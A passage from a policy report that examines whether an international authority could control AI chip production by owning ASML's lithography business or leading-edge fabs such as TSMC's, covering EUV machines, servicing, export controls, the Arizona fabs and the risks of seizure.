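1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. A laser hits each droplet with a weak pulse that flattens it, then with a strong pulse that turns it into a plasma, which gives off EUV light.
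2. A curved mirror collects the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. Tin debris slowly dirties this mirror, so engineers have to clean or replace it.
3. More mirrors shape the light into a narrow strip and direct it onto the mask. The mask is a mirror too, and carries the pattern for one layer in material that absorbs the light.
4. A last set of mirrors shrinks the image and projects it onto the wafer.
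5. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, so that the strip of light sweeps the whole pattern across one patch of the wafer. The wafer stage, the moving table under the wafer, then shifts to the next patch.

Each mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that falls on it, so after ten reflections less than 3 percent is left. The power of the light source therefore largely determines how fast the machine can print. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 230 wafers an hour for the current main model, the NXE:3800E, compared with 160 for the previous one. A wafer goes through the machine once for every layer that needs EUV. At 230 wafers an hour, a machine that never stopped would make about 2 million exposures a year.

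### One seller and its suppliers

Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals in older kinds of lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML shipped its first model for volume production in 2018, after decades of research, and spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has more than 100,000 parts. ASML also ships 90 percent of immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, which hold a layer of water between lens and wafer to print finer lines.

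ASML designs and assembles the machines but depends on other companies for the hardest parts. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is its only supplier of optics, according to a longform.social blog article about ASML's annual report. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that hit tin to produce the ultraviolet light. heise online attributes the slow growth of ASML's output partly to its dependence on these two firms. Both would be hard to replace. A new mirror maker, for example, would need years to learn to polish and measure surfaces to atomic accuracy. An authority that owned ASML but lost Zeiss's cooperation would soon have no new machines to sell or withhold.

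ASML's sales and plans, with the later years worked out from its growth targets, are as follows:

| Year | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | 129 |
| 2025 | 48 | 131 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 65 | about 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | about 170 |
| 2028 (under study in July 2026) | about 110 | about 220 |

The EUV figures from 2026 on come from ASML's second-quarter results (ASML, 2026) and exclude the newest "high-NA" machines, which collect light over a wider angle to print finer detail. ASML sold four of these in 2025. By October even the planned expansion looked too small to meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028, and that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

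Sales from 2024 to 2026 come to about 157 EUV machines. The installed base is larger because it also includes the machines ASML delivered from 2018 to 2023.

### What a halt in sales would do

ASML supplies both logic and HBM makers, and in 2025 it shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging. Buying ASML would give the authority more of the chain's companies as customers than any other single purchase. But the authority would have only volume control, and the machines ASML's customers already have can print far more AI chips than the industry now makes.

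One or two dozen EUV machines would probably have been enough for all the 2025 chips of the four largest AI chip designers, including the HBM, and ASML sold 92 machines in 2024 and 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that those chips used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, that makes 8 million exposures, which four machines running at full speed could do in a year. The true number of machines might be three times as high, because machines stop for maintenance and many layers need more light than the rated speed assumes. HBM adds some more, though memory dies have fewer EUV layers.

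AI companies could therefore keep growing for some time after sales of new machines stopped, by outbidding phone and computer makers for wafers. They have fewer of these wafers left to bid for as AI takes over TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. Once few phone wafers remain on those lines, further growth will require new machines. Control of ASML would then come closer to control of AI chips, though it would still only limit how fast their number could grow.

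An authority that owned ASML would have some choice among customers. Demand for the machines exceeds supply, so whoever runs ASML has to decide who waits, and the authority could favour Intel over TSMC or logic makers over memory makers. It could control whether a buyer used the machines for phone chips or AI chips only by writing a limit on AI wafers into the sales contract. Inspectors would then have to check inside the fab, much as they would under a licence.

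Limiting the number of machines would not hold output steady, because ASML keeps making them faster. In a video on its first-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it had raised the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, that the next model would reach 260, and that a more powerful light source would allow 330 in 2031. A fab that replaced its machines one for one could print over 40 percent more wafers in 2031 than now. The authority would have to limit exposures instead, and refuse upgrades as well as new machines.

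### Reaching the machines already in fabs

ASML services and upgrades its machines for as long as they run. Customers paid about €8.6 billion for this in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Engineers have to replace worn parts and clean mirrors. Many used parts go back to ASML, which reuses 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factory. An owner of ASML could withhold this support from one customer or from all of them.

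The best evidence on what a loss of servicing would do comes from deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in China. According to the American Enterprise Institute, they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, and they could run indefinitely if servicing continues. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without servicing. Both think tanks want servicing stopped, and neither estimates how long a machine would last without it.

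A fab that expected to lose servicing would stock up on parts, and once those ran out it could strip some machines to keep others running. Output would probably decline over months or a few years. EUV machines would likely fail sooner than DUV machines, because their light sources wear out their own parts faster. Withdrawing servicing would therefore reduce output sooner than halting sales, but too slowly for an emergency.

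A remote switch could be much faster. ASML (2026) said in its second-quarter results video that many of its upgrades are mainly software, so they raise a machine's output immediately and take up little machine time. ASML could presumably also write software that stops a machine. A fab could easily evade a stop command by disconnecting the machine from the network. A permission that expired every month would be harder to evade, because a disconnected machine would stop when its permission ran out.

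Such a lock would have to withstand years of work by engineers with physical access to the machine. Experience with DUV machines is discouraging, because Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on ASML's DUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The US Commerce Department restricted licences in December 2024 for software that could unlock these machines for more advanced work. The lock would also require Taiwan and South Korea to let a foreign body halt their most valuable factories at will, and anyone who stole the codes could halt them too. Even if everyone accepted the lock, using it would stop production of phone chips as well as AI chips.

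The authority could also lease out its machines while retaining ownership, as the atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have done with its reactor fuel. A lease would strengthen the authority's case in court, but the authority could hardly remove a machine with 100,000 parts from a fab if the host government objected.

Ownership would give the authority good information even if it never stopped a machine. ASML's teams install the machines and service many of them, so the company should know where nearly all of them are and roughly how heavily they are used. An inspectorate would have to collect that information fab by fab.

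### Chips made without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, has already made useful AI chips without EUV machines. It produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 using immersion DUV machines. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines close enough together for such a chip, so the fab uses multi-patterning: it splits the pattern among two to four masks and prints them in turn, fitting each set of lines between those already printed. Each extra exposure takes machine time and could misalign the pattern or introduce a defect.

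The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 percent of the dies work. At that cost, most companies would have no reason to use it. Huawei, SMIC's main customer for these chips, has been willing to pay because it cannot buy from TSMC.

The number of chips China could make this way is more debatable. Fedasiuk and Torres start from the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. They assume that China bought 70 percent of them, or about 90 machines, and that each can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. They conclude that these machines alone could support several million 7-nanometre wafers.

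The estimate of several million wafers looks like an upper bound. The 90 machines could make about 216 million exposures a year if they never stopped. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest need two to four exposures each, so each wafer needs about 100 exposures. If these machines did all the work, they could process about 2 million wafers a year. To reach several million, fabs would have to print the coarser layers on cheaper machines. Some of the 90 machines presumably also went to memory makers and to fabs that make simpler chips.

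Even the lower figure is much more than Huawei needs. Its 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies would take about 115,000 wafers if each wafer held 70 dies and only a fifth of them worked. Yet the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China makes only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the American-led supply chain. Most of the 800,000 AI chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. So a shortage of lithography machines probably isn't what limits China now. Low yields and the supply of Chinese HBM are more likely limits. If so, refusing China new DUV machines would do little to reduce its AI chip output for several years, unless the existing ones stopped working.

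SMIC's method, however, depends on ASML. An authority that bought the company for its EUV machines would also acquire its 90 percent share of immersion DUV shipments and the servicing of several hundred DUV machines in China. It could then restrict SMIC's way around EUV too, though again slowly. An authority that took over only the EUV business would leave the DUV business that supplies SMIC in private hands.

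### Chinese lithography machines

A more complete bypass would use Chinese machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At five a year, China would need 18 years to replace the machines it bought in 2024. Chinese firms have done much better with etching and deposition equipment, so their slow progress in lithography is probably due more to the difficulty of the machines than to a lack of money.

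China also has an EUV prototype, but James reports that it has not made any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of only the light source. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the company claims 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, and that the source is three to five years from mass production.

ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2026, although its current machines use weaker ones. If a 1,000-watt source gave 330 wafers an hour and printing speed were proportional to power, a 15-watt source would give about five. That is about 43,000 exposures a year, enough for about 2,000 wafers at 20 exposures each. Langdao Silex would also need mirrors, masks and a wafer stage to match, and Zeiss's mirrors may be harder to copy than the light source.

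*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn also said he had yet to hear of a DUV machine that China announced some years ago being used in mass production. The start of immersion DUV production in July weakens that example a little, because it shows that some of the machines China announces do eventually work, though years later.

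Groves's mistake about Soviet industry in 1948 is a reason for caution, but a handful of bombs was enough to end the American monopoly, while a state with a handful of slow EUV machines would have too few chips to compete in AI. The relevant date for an authority is when a rival could build dozens of reliable machines a year, which is probably well into the 2030s. A refusal to sell EUV machines would so have time to take effect before anyone could copy them, though it would have less effect on a state that was content with multi-patterning.

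### Export controls and the MATCH Act

Governments have used ASML's monopoly on EUV machines without owning the company. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the machines out of China, and the Dutch government has banned their export there since 2019. China has no EUV machines in commercial production, so by that narrow measure the ban has worked as well as ownership would have.

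Controls on DUV machines came later than those on EUV machines and let more machines through. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. The Dutch then required licences for advanced immersion machines but did not extend their controls to the rest of the advanced range until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute describes this as a two-year window, in which Chinese firms bought large numbers of machines. American rules also depend mainly on whether the buyer is a listed company and what use it declares. Unlisted firms can therefore buy machines that listed firms cannot, and a machine may end up being used for something other than its declared purpose.

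The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close some of these gaps. Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced it on 2 April 2026. CNAS describes its main provisions:

- It would ban the sale of critical chipmaking tools, including immersion DUV machines and some etching equipment, to advanced fabs in China, except those under American or allied control.
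- It would ban servicing and technical support for the same fabs.
- It would cover SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Hua Hong and CXMT would come under such restrictions for the first time.
- It would give allied governments 150 days after enactment to make enough progress in aligning their own rules. After that the US Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies directly, although a national security waiver could allow more time.

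The bill was still before Congress when CNAS wrote about it on 21 April. If it passed, several hundred machines would lose their maker's support at about the same time, which would test the servicing question on a large scale.

Opponents of tighter controls argue that restrictions push China to build its own equipment. CNAS replies that servicing already helps China build it, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign specialists who maintain the machines. Both effects are plausible. China made an independent chip industry an official goal in 2015, years before most of the controls, and has spent tens of billions of dollars on it, so the controls can hardly be its main reason for pursuing one. But they do give Chinese fabs a reason to buy inferior Chinese machines, and a new lithography company may need early customers more than anything else.

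An international authority that refused to supply machines to anyone would give countries besides China a reason to copy ASML. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have no such reason while ASML sells to them, and they have better engineers and suppliers than China does.

### Taking over ASML

A transfer would involve one company, ASML, which has its headquarters in Veldhoven in the Netherlands. Valued at 20 times its 2025 profit of €9.6 billion, ASML would cost about €190 billion. Shareholders would want much more, since it earned €5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

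The authority would also inherit ASML's existing orders. By July 2026 customers had placed nearly all the EUV orders that ASML could fill in 2027 and a large number for 2028. An authority that wanted to cut sales would have to break those contracts or wait until they were filled, unless the treaty cancelled them. The treaty negotiations would be public and probably long, and the Chinese purchases before September 2024 suggest that customers would try to stockpile in the meantime. ASML has no spare EUV machines to sell them, but they could stockpile parts, which would weaken the authority's later control through servicing.

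Member governments could easily cover the authority's losses if it stopped selling machines but kept everything else going. In 2025 ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €4.2 billion more than it cost, while research, sales and administration cost €6.0 billion, so without machine sales the shortfall would have been about €1.8 billion. It would be larger if the authority also refused upgrades, because it would lose some of the service income. Zeiss, Trumpf and ASML's other suppliers would also lose their orders for parts for new machines. Unless they were paid to stay ready, they would move their specialists to other work, and after a few years the authority might be unable to restart production.

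Legal control is spread across several countries, even though ASML has a single headquarters. The Dutch government already decides who may receive EUV machines, and it would have to give up that power along with its most important technology company. Germany would still have jurisdiction over Zeiss and Trumpf. ASML employs more than 44,000 people at over 60 locations on three continents, including sites in China, Taiwan and South Korea. The service engineers who matter most for controlling the machines already installed often work in customers' fabs.

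In practice, the United States would have a veto over the authority's sales. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes light sources, is in California. Under its foreign direct product rules, the American government claims control over goods made anywhere with American technology, and the American Enterprise Institute argues that Washington could use these rules to stop shipments of Dutch machines with American components. An authority that bought ASML without American consent could be unable to sell machines to buyers Washington opposed. Even with American consent, it would have to persuade every other member that Washington would not use the same rules to choose its customers.

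## Leading-edge chip fabs

The owner of a fab can choose which chips to make, because a fab needs a chip's design to manufacture it, whereas ASML has no say in what customers print on the machines it sells. An authority that owned the leading-edge fabs could therefore refuse to make AI chips and still make phone chips. It would also become the main supplier to much of the electronics industry, and it would depend on engineers, whom a treaty can't transfer along with the fabs.

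### From blank wafer to working die

A customer sends its design to the fab as a set of patterns, one for each layer, and technicians turn each pattern into a mask. A wafer then spends about three months in the fab and goes through around a thousand steps. In the first weeks, the fab builds the transistors. Its machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. In the later weeks, the fab adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring to connect the transistors. Finally, a tester presses fine needles against every die and records which work.

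Any of these steps can ruin a die. If 99.9 percent of dies came through each step unharmed, only 37 percent would survive a thousand steps. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent would. Nobody can calculate in advance all the temperatures, gas flows and timings needed to raise survival from 37 to 90 percent, so engineers find them by running wafers, tracing failed dies back to the step that damaged them and adjusting that step. They measure wafers along the way, but some faults appear only in the final test, so they may wait weeks to learn whether a change has worked.

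Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that a single defect ruins a die:

share of dies that work = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone die of 1 cm² | Large AI die of 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

Real AI dies have higher yields than these figures, because designers include spare circuits and sell some dies with the faulty parts switched off. The difference between the columns still matters for a handover. If a takeover went badly and defects rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimetre, the fab would make about two thirds as many working phone dies as before, but hardly any large AI dies. That would be acceptable to an authority that only wanted to restrain AI, but not to member governments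 that had been promised a share of the chips.

Fabs learn to avoid defects mostly by processing wafers, so a busy fab learns faster than a quiet one. According to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, Intel and TSMC have both long perfected each new process at one fab, then copied its machines, settings and steps exactly at the others. Even TSMC has trouble with new processes at first. Chiam and colleagues recount that the first version of its 3-nanometre process had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, and that more customers adopted the process after TSMC released a simpler version with far fewer EUV layers. The start of 2-nanometre production was the main reason TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张.

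### TSMC and its three rivals

TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent. These figures include old processes and leave out the chips Intel makes for itself, so TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity, about 90 percent, is a better guide for an authority. In the third quarter TSMC earned 69 percent of its wafer revenue from processes of 5 nanometres and below.

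Three other companies have leading-edge fabs or are building one:

| Company | Newest process in volume production | Main leading-edge sites |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2 nm, since late 2025 | Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Tainan, Taiwan; Phoenix, Arizona |
| Samsung | 2 nm, since late 2025 | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea; a new site in Taylor, Texas |
| Intel | 18A, its competitor to 2 nm, since late 2025 | Chandler, Arizona; Hillsboro, Oregon; Leixlip, Ireland |
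| Rapidus | None; 2 nm planned for 2027 | Chitose, Japan |

A company can keep its sites, machines and money and still fall behind, as Intel did. Intel led the world in chipmaking until the 2010s, but by April 2024 it was buying about 30 percent of the silicon in its chips from outside and sending its most advanced designs to TSMC. The American government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025 but got no seat on the board, so it has very little say over the fabs. Rapidus, a start-up founded in 2022 with Japanese government support, uses a process developed with IBM. It had made test transistors by July 2025 but has no record of making chips in volume.

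Samsung is the more serious alternative. In 2025, Nvidia and Qualcomm were reportedly considering it for a good part of their 2-nanometre designs, despite its yield problems, to avoid depending on a single supplier. Samsung's revenue grew by 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, helped by new orders for the logic die at the bottom of each HBM stack, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). The owner of the leading-edge fabs would therefore also have some control over memory.

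New entrants are rare because a competitive fab has to be enormous. A large one costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to American Affairs. TSMC classes its fabs by how many wafers they can start each month: about 10,000 for a "mini-fab", 25,000 for a "mega-fab" and over 100,000 for a "giga-fab". It had four giga-fabs in 2025, all in Taiwan. Large fabs are cheaper to run partly because they can cope better with machine breakdowns. A fab with three EUV machines loses a third of its capacity when one stops, while a fab with 30 can cover the gap with one or two spares.

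Buying TSMC alone would give the authority control of nearly all current AI die production, but it would also give Samsung, Intel and Rapidus a strong incentive to expand. Customers that the authority turned away would bring them revenue and production experience, so their present weakness is a poor guide to how well they would compete. To keep control for long, the authority would also have to own their fabs, which are spread across the United States, South Korea, Ireland and Japan, or the treaty would have to forbid these companies from making AI dies.

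### Choosing which designs to print

Before production begins, a fab's owner knows who the customer is and how large the die is, and it can examine the layout because it holds the masks. It can refuse the order, limit the number of wafers or stop a batch partway through. If TSMC's 3-nanometre lines start 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month and each takes three months, they hold about half a million unfinished wafers. An owner that refused new orders without stopping batches already in progress would go on producing AI dies for another three months.

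The owner could also count working dies from its own test results instead of relying on a private fab's reported yield. It would still need to guard against theft by its own staff.

A fab's owner is also well placed to see what AI companies are planning. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that the company has a fairly clear view of its customers' products and production plans several years ahead. He said it also sends its own teams to check progress on construction and power supply at American data centres. TSMC does this to avoid building too many fabs, but the same information would give an authority early warning of a large increase in computing power.

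The authority would still have to decide what an AI chip is. Nvidia's largest dies are an easy case, but gaming graphics processors and some server processors can also run AI models. A rule based on die size would be easy to get around, because designers can split a large processor into several smaller dies and join them in the package, as AMD often does. A fab owner can question customers and refuse suspicious designs instead of relying on one fixed rule. This discretion would worry chip designers, and governments might well insist on published criteria, which designers would try to evade.

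A much larger problem with owning the fabs is that they mostly make chips for other uses. TSMC shipped about 15 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). If the four largest AI chip designers used about 400,000 of them for logic dies, AI accounted for less than 3 percent of the total. TSMC says its chips go into more than 12,000 products for over 500 companies. An authority could leave the older fabs in private hands, but even among leading-edge wafers, the four designers used only about a tenth in 2025.

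TSMC's revenue has already shifted a long way towards AI. Phones fell from 30 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 21 percent a year later, while high-performance computing rose from 57 to 68 percent. That category also includes PC and server processors and networking chips, so it overstates AI's share. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that Nvidia would overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026, accounting for 22 percent of revenue to Apple's 18 percent.

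Owning only the lines that make AI chips would probably not work, because TSMC moves work and machines between lines too freely. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production and shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. It also sends some layers of 3-nanometre wafers to other fabs to increase the main lines' output, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. A neighbouring private line that makes phone chips could produce AI dies as soon as it had the masks, so the authority would have to inspect every line it did not own.

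The same flexibility would help an authority that wanted to cut AI output without closing a fab. The Decoder cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now going to phones would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. An owner could instead move wafers from Rubin to phones. The line would keep running, which would avoid the worst effect of closing a fab, the loss of engineers and their process knowledge, and the authority could resume AI production later. It would lose money, since AI companies currently pay more for wafers, and phone makers might not want that many.

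### Fabs and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford

The atomic production plants of 1946 had no comparable civilian business. Oak Ridge enriched uranium and Hanford made plutonium, and either product could go into a bomb. Owning the plants therefore meant controlling the dangerous material itself, with little effect on ordinary industry. A leading-edge fab makes one component of an AI chip, and that component is of little use without memory and packaging. The fab also makes phone components on the same machines. Owning it would give an international authority less control over the finished product than the atomic authority would have had, and far more people would object to the ownership.

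Fabs do have one clear advantage over the 1946 plants, because theft would be easier to detect and less serious. The authority could number each die, and stealing a few dies would matter less than stealing a few kilograms of plutonium, since a large AI system needs tens of thousands of chips.

Hanford is also a precedent for owning a plant without the expertise to run it. The American government owned the site, but the chemical company DuPont ran it until September 1946, when General Electric took over. An authority could likewise own TSMC's fabs and set their output and list of customers, while TSMC ran the lines under contract. That would meet Wei's condition that TSMC must operate any plant it is involved in. The 1946 consultants would have objected that an owner who leaves operations to someone else soon knows too little to notice when the operator cheats. The authority would at least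 need its own engineers in the scheduling and test departments, where people decide what to run and count what comes out.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

The best evidence on how well leading-edge production works after being moved comes from Phoenix, where TSMC has been trying since 2020 to reproduce its Taiwanese fabs. TSMC first planned to invest $12 billion, then raised this to about $40 billion for two fabs in December 2022 (TSMC 2022). By July 2026 the plan had grown to $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging plants, an average of $22 billion each. TSMC confirmed that total in December after President Trump put it at $365 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

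TSMC postponed the opening of the first fab from 2024 to 2025. EnkiAI's *TSMC Semiconductor Capacity, 15% Price Hike on 3 nm Chips*, citing the BBC, attributes the delay to a shortage of skilled labour. TSMC brought in experienced workers from Taiwan, and the New York Times reported in August 2024 that they made up about half of the 2,200 employees then in Phoenix. The fab began volume production in late 2024, the year TSMC had originally planned to open it.

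TSMC's Arizona fab employs more than 3,500 people and has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city promotes the project and presumably got the yield claim from TSMC, but other evidence supports it. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab is contributing to profits.

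The later fabs are at various stages:

| Fab | Process | Start of volume production | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Late 2024 | In production |
| Second | 3 nm | 2026 in the first plan, then 2028, now the third quarter of 2027 | Building finished in 2025; TSMC is installing machines |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor A16 | Planned by the end of the decade | Machines to arrive from September 2027 |
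| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | No date found in TSMC's announcements | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | No date announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December |

Once a fab building is finished, most of the remaining time before it produces chips is spent installing and testing equipment. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that, after TSMC installs the equipment, it can take up to a year to qualify the lines and increase output. Each customer also has to qualify its own designs on the new line. Demand can speed this up a little. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that Wei said in January 2026 that American customers had urged TSMC to hurry, and that it had moved production at its second Arizona fab forward from 2028. Even so, Phoenix will get the 3-nanometre process about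 four years after Taiwan did.

Production abroad also costs more. TSMC expects the start-up of its overseas fabs, which include one in Japan, to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. The loss is small next to TSMC's gross margin of 66 percent, but these fabs still account for a small part of its sales, so their costs must be much higher than those of the Taiwanese fabs. If they brought in a tenth of revenue, for example, a loss of 2 points overall would mean that their margin was about 20 points lower and their cost per dollar of sales roughly 60 percent higher.

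TSMC had about as many advantages in Arizona as anyone moving a fab could hope for. It owned the process, its suppliers and customers wanted the project to succeed, and the American government supported it. TSMC still took about four years to get from choosing a site to volume production, with a process that was no longer its newest. But the Arizona yields suggest that an organisation with the process knowledge can take it elsewhere if enough experienced people agree to go.

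An authority would normally take over working fabs where they stand, and if the staff stayed, production could continue from the first day. Arizona is a guide to two harder cases. In one, many of the engineers leave after the takeover, and the authority has to rebuild its teams. In the other, the members of a treaty want the fabs spread among them, as the UN commission of 1947 wanted atomic plants to be. Governments could afford the extra cost, but they would have to wait about four years for each new site and depend on the fabs in Taiwan until then.

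### What the title to a fab includes

TSMC would cost about $1.1 trillion at 20 times its 2025 profit, the multiple used above for ASML. Its shareholders would ask for more, since it earned about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Twenty new fabs at $30 billion each would cost $600 billion, so a large part of the price would be for something other than buildings and machines. Some of that part would be for monopoly profits, which an authority might not want to keep, and much of the rest would be for the organisation that gets working dies out of the machines.

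Buying TSMC's sites would give the authority the land, buildings and equipment, and buying the company would add its patents, written process recipes and contracts. The recipes would be of limited use without TSMC's engineers, because they record the settings that worked on particular machines and need constant adjustment as parts wear and materials vary. The engineers could resign the day after a sale, and Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would be eager to hire them. The authority could offer high pay, and few of the engineers would want to leave Taiwan. But some might refuse to work for a body meant to hold back the industry they had built, and those most in demand elsewhere could leave most easily.

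Owning a fab would not give the authority control over its suppliers. TSMC's 2022 release on the Arizona project names six long-standing makers of its tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, ASM and ASML from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. Fabs also need a steady supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts. At the groundbreaking in December 2026, Wei told customers that he had no more chips to give them and joked that the equipment makers were to blame for not sending enough machines, according to 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026). He added that TSMC could not carry out its plans without its suppliers. The authority would depend on suppliers too, and the US, Dutch and Japanese governments could cut off its tools.

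The authority could lose customers' trust even if every engineer and supplier stayed. A chip designer gives the fab its most valuable secrets, sometimes years before the product goes on sale. TSMC designs no chips, so its customers have little reason to fear that it will copy theirs. Intel does design chips, and according to American Affairs this has held back its attempts to make chips for other companies. Customers fear that Intel will give its own wafers priority, learn from their orders which products are selling, and use what it discovers while fixing their yield problems. In 2024 Intel began to turn its fabs into a separate subsidiary with its own board, largely to reassure these customers.

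An international authority would have no products of its own to favour, but its member governments would. Nvidia might reasonably fear that a Chinese official would pass its designs to Huawei, and a Chinese designer would have the same fear about American officials. If the authority owned every leading-edge fab, customers would have to use its fabs anyway, but they could withhold information that its engineers need to raise yields. The authority would probably need to strictly separate the staff who see designs from the officials who answer to governments, which would make it harder for those officials to judge whether a design was an AI chip.

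A state investor has taken over leading-edge fabs once before, though not the most advanced ones. In 2008 AMD gave up making its own chips and sold its factories to the government of Abu Dhabi, which formed GlobalFoundries from them. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories in 2015 and still runs fabs in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The fabs kept working after the change of owner, but the company's newest process remained at 12 nanometres and it left the market for the most advanced chips. This was probably mainly because it had too few customers to cover the cost of keeping up, and an authority that had all the customers would not have this problem. An authority could also deliberately stop developing new processes. That would slow the growth of AI computing without closing any fabs, provided nobody outside its control developed the next process.

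Taiwan's consent may be harder to get than any of this. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims the island. Yet an authority would need China's membership more than any other country's if it wanted to treat new fabs elsewhere as a warning sign. If China joined, its officials would help run Taiwan's most important factories. A Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to agree to that without security guarantees far beyond what a chip treaty normally contains.

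### Whether a seized fab would run

Discussing a possible Chinese invasion, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that the company's fabs depend on a real-time connection with the outside world for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis. "If you take them over by force, you can no longer make them operable," he said, as quoted in van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*. Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC chairman on Chinese invasion of Taiwan* adds that he was referring to the global supply chain, not simply to TSMC refusing to work for an invader.

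Liu had an interest in saying this, because an invader who believed him would have less to gain. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, agreed in Fortune (2023) that all fabs in Taiwan need regular supplies of parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Neither says how long a fab could run on the supplies it has in store. It could presumably run for weeks or months, depending on which material ran out first, and a government planning a seizure could stockpile beforehand.

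If Liu is right, the fabs would be safer to put under international ownership than the atomic plants of 1946. Baruch thought a country that seized one of those plants could have a bomb within 12 months. A country that seized a fab would soon run short of supplies if other countries cut it off, and it would still need memory and packaging to turn its dies into AI chips. The authority's remedy would be an embargo, which governments can impose much more readily than they can send troops.

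This protection depends on where the fab is, however. China would lose its foreign suppliers if it seized a fab in Taiwan, but the United States could probably keep the Phoenix fabs supplied if it withdrew from the treaty and took them over. Three of the six toolmakers that TSMC named are American, and Washington has considerable power over the other three through its rules on American technology. Once TSMC has completed the fabs it has announced, about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. If the United States took over the fabs then, it would still need their engineers to cooperate, but many of them would be Americans.

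## Advanced packaging plants

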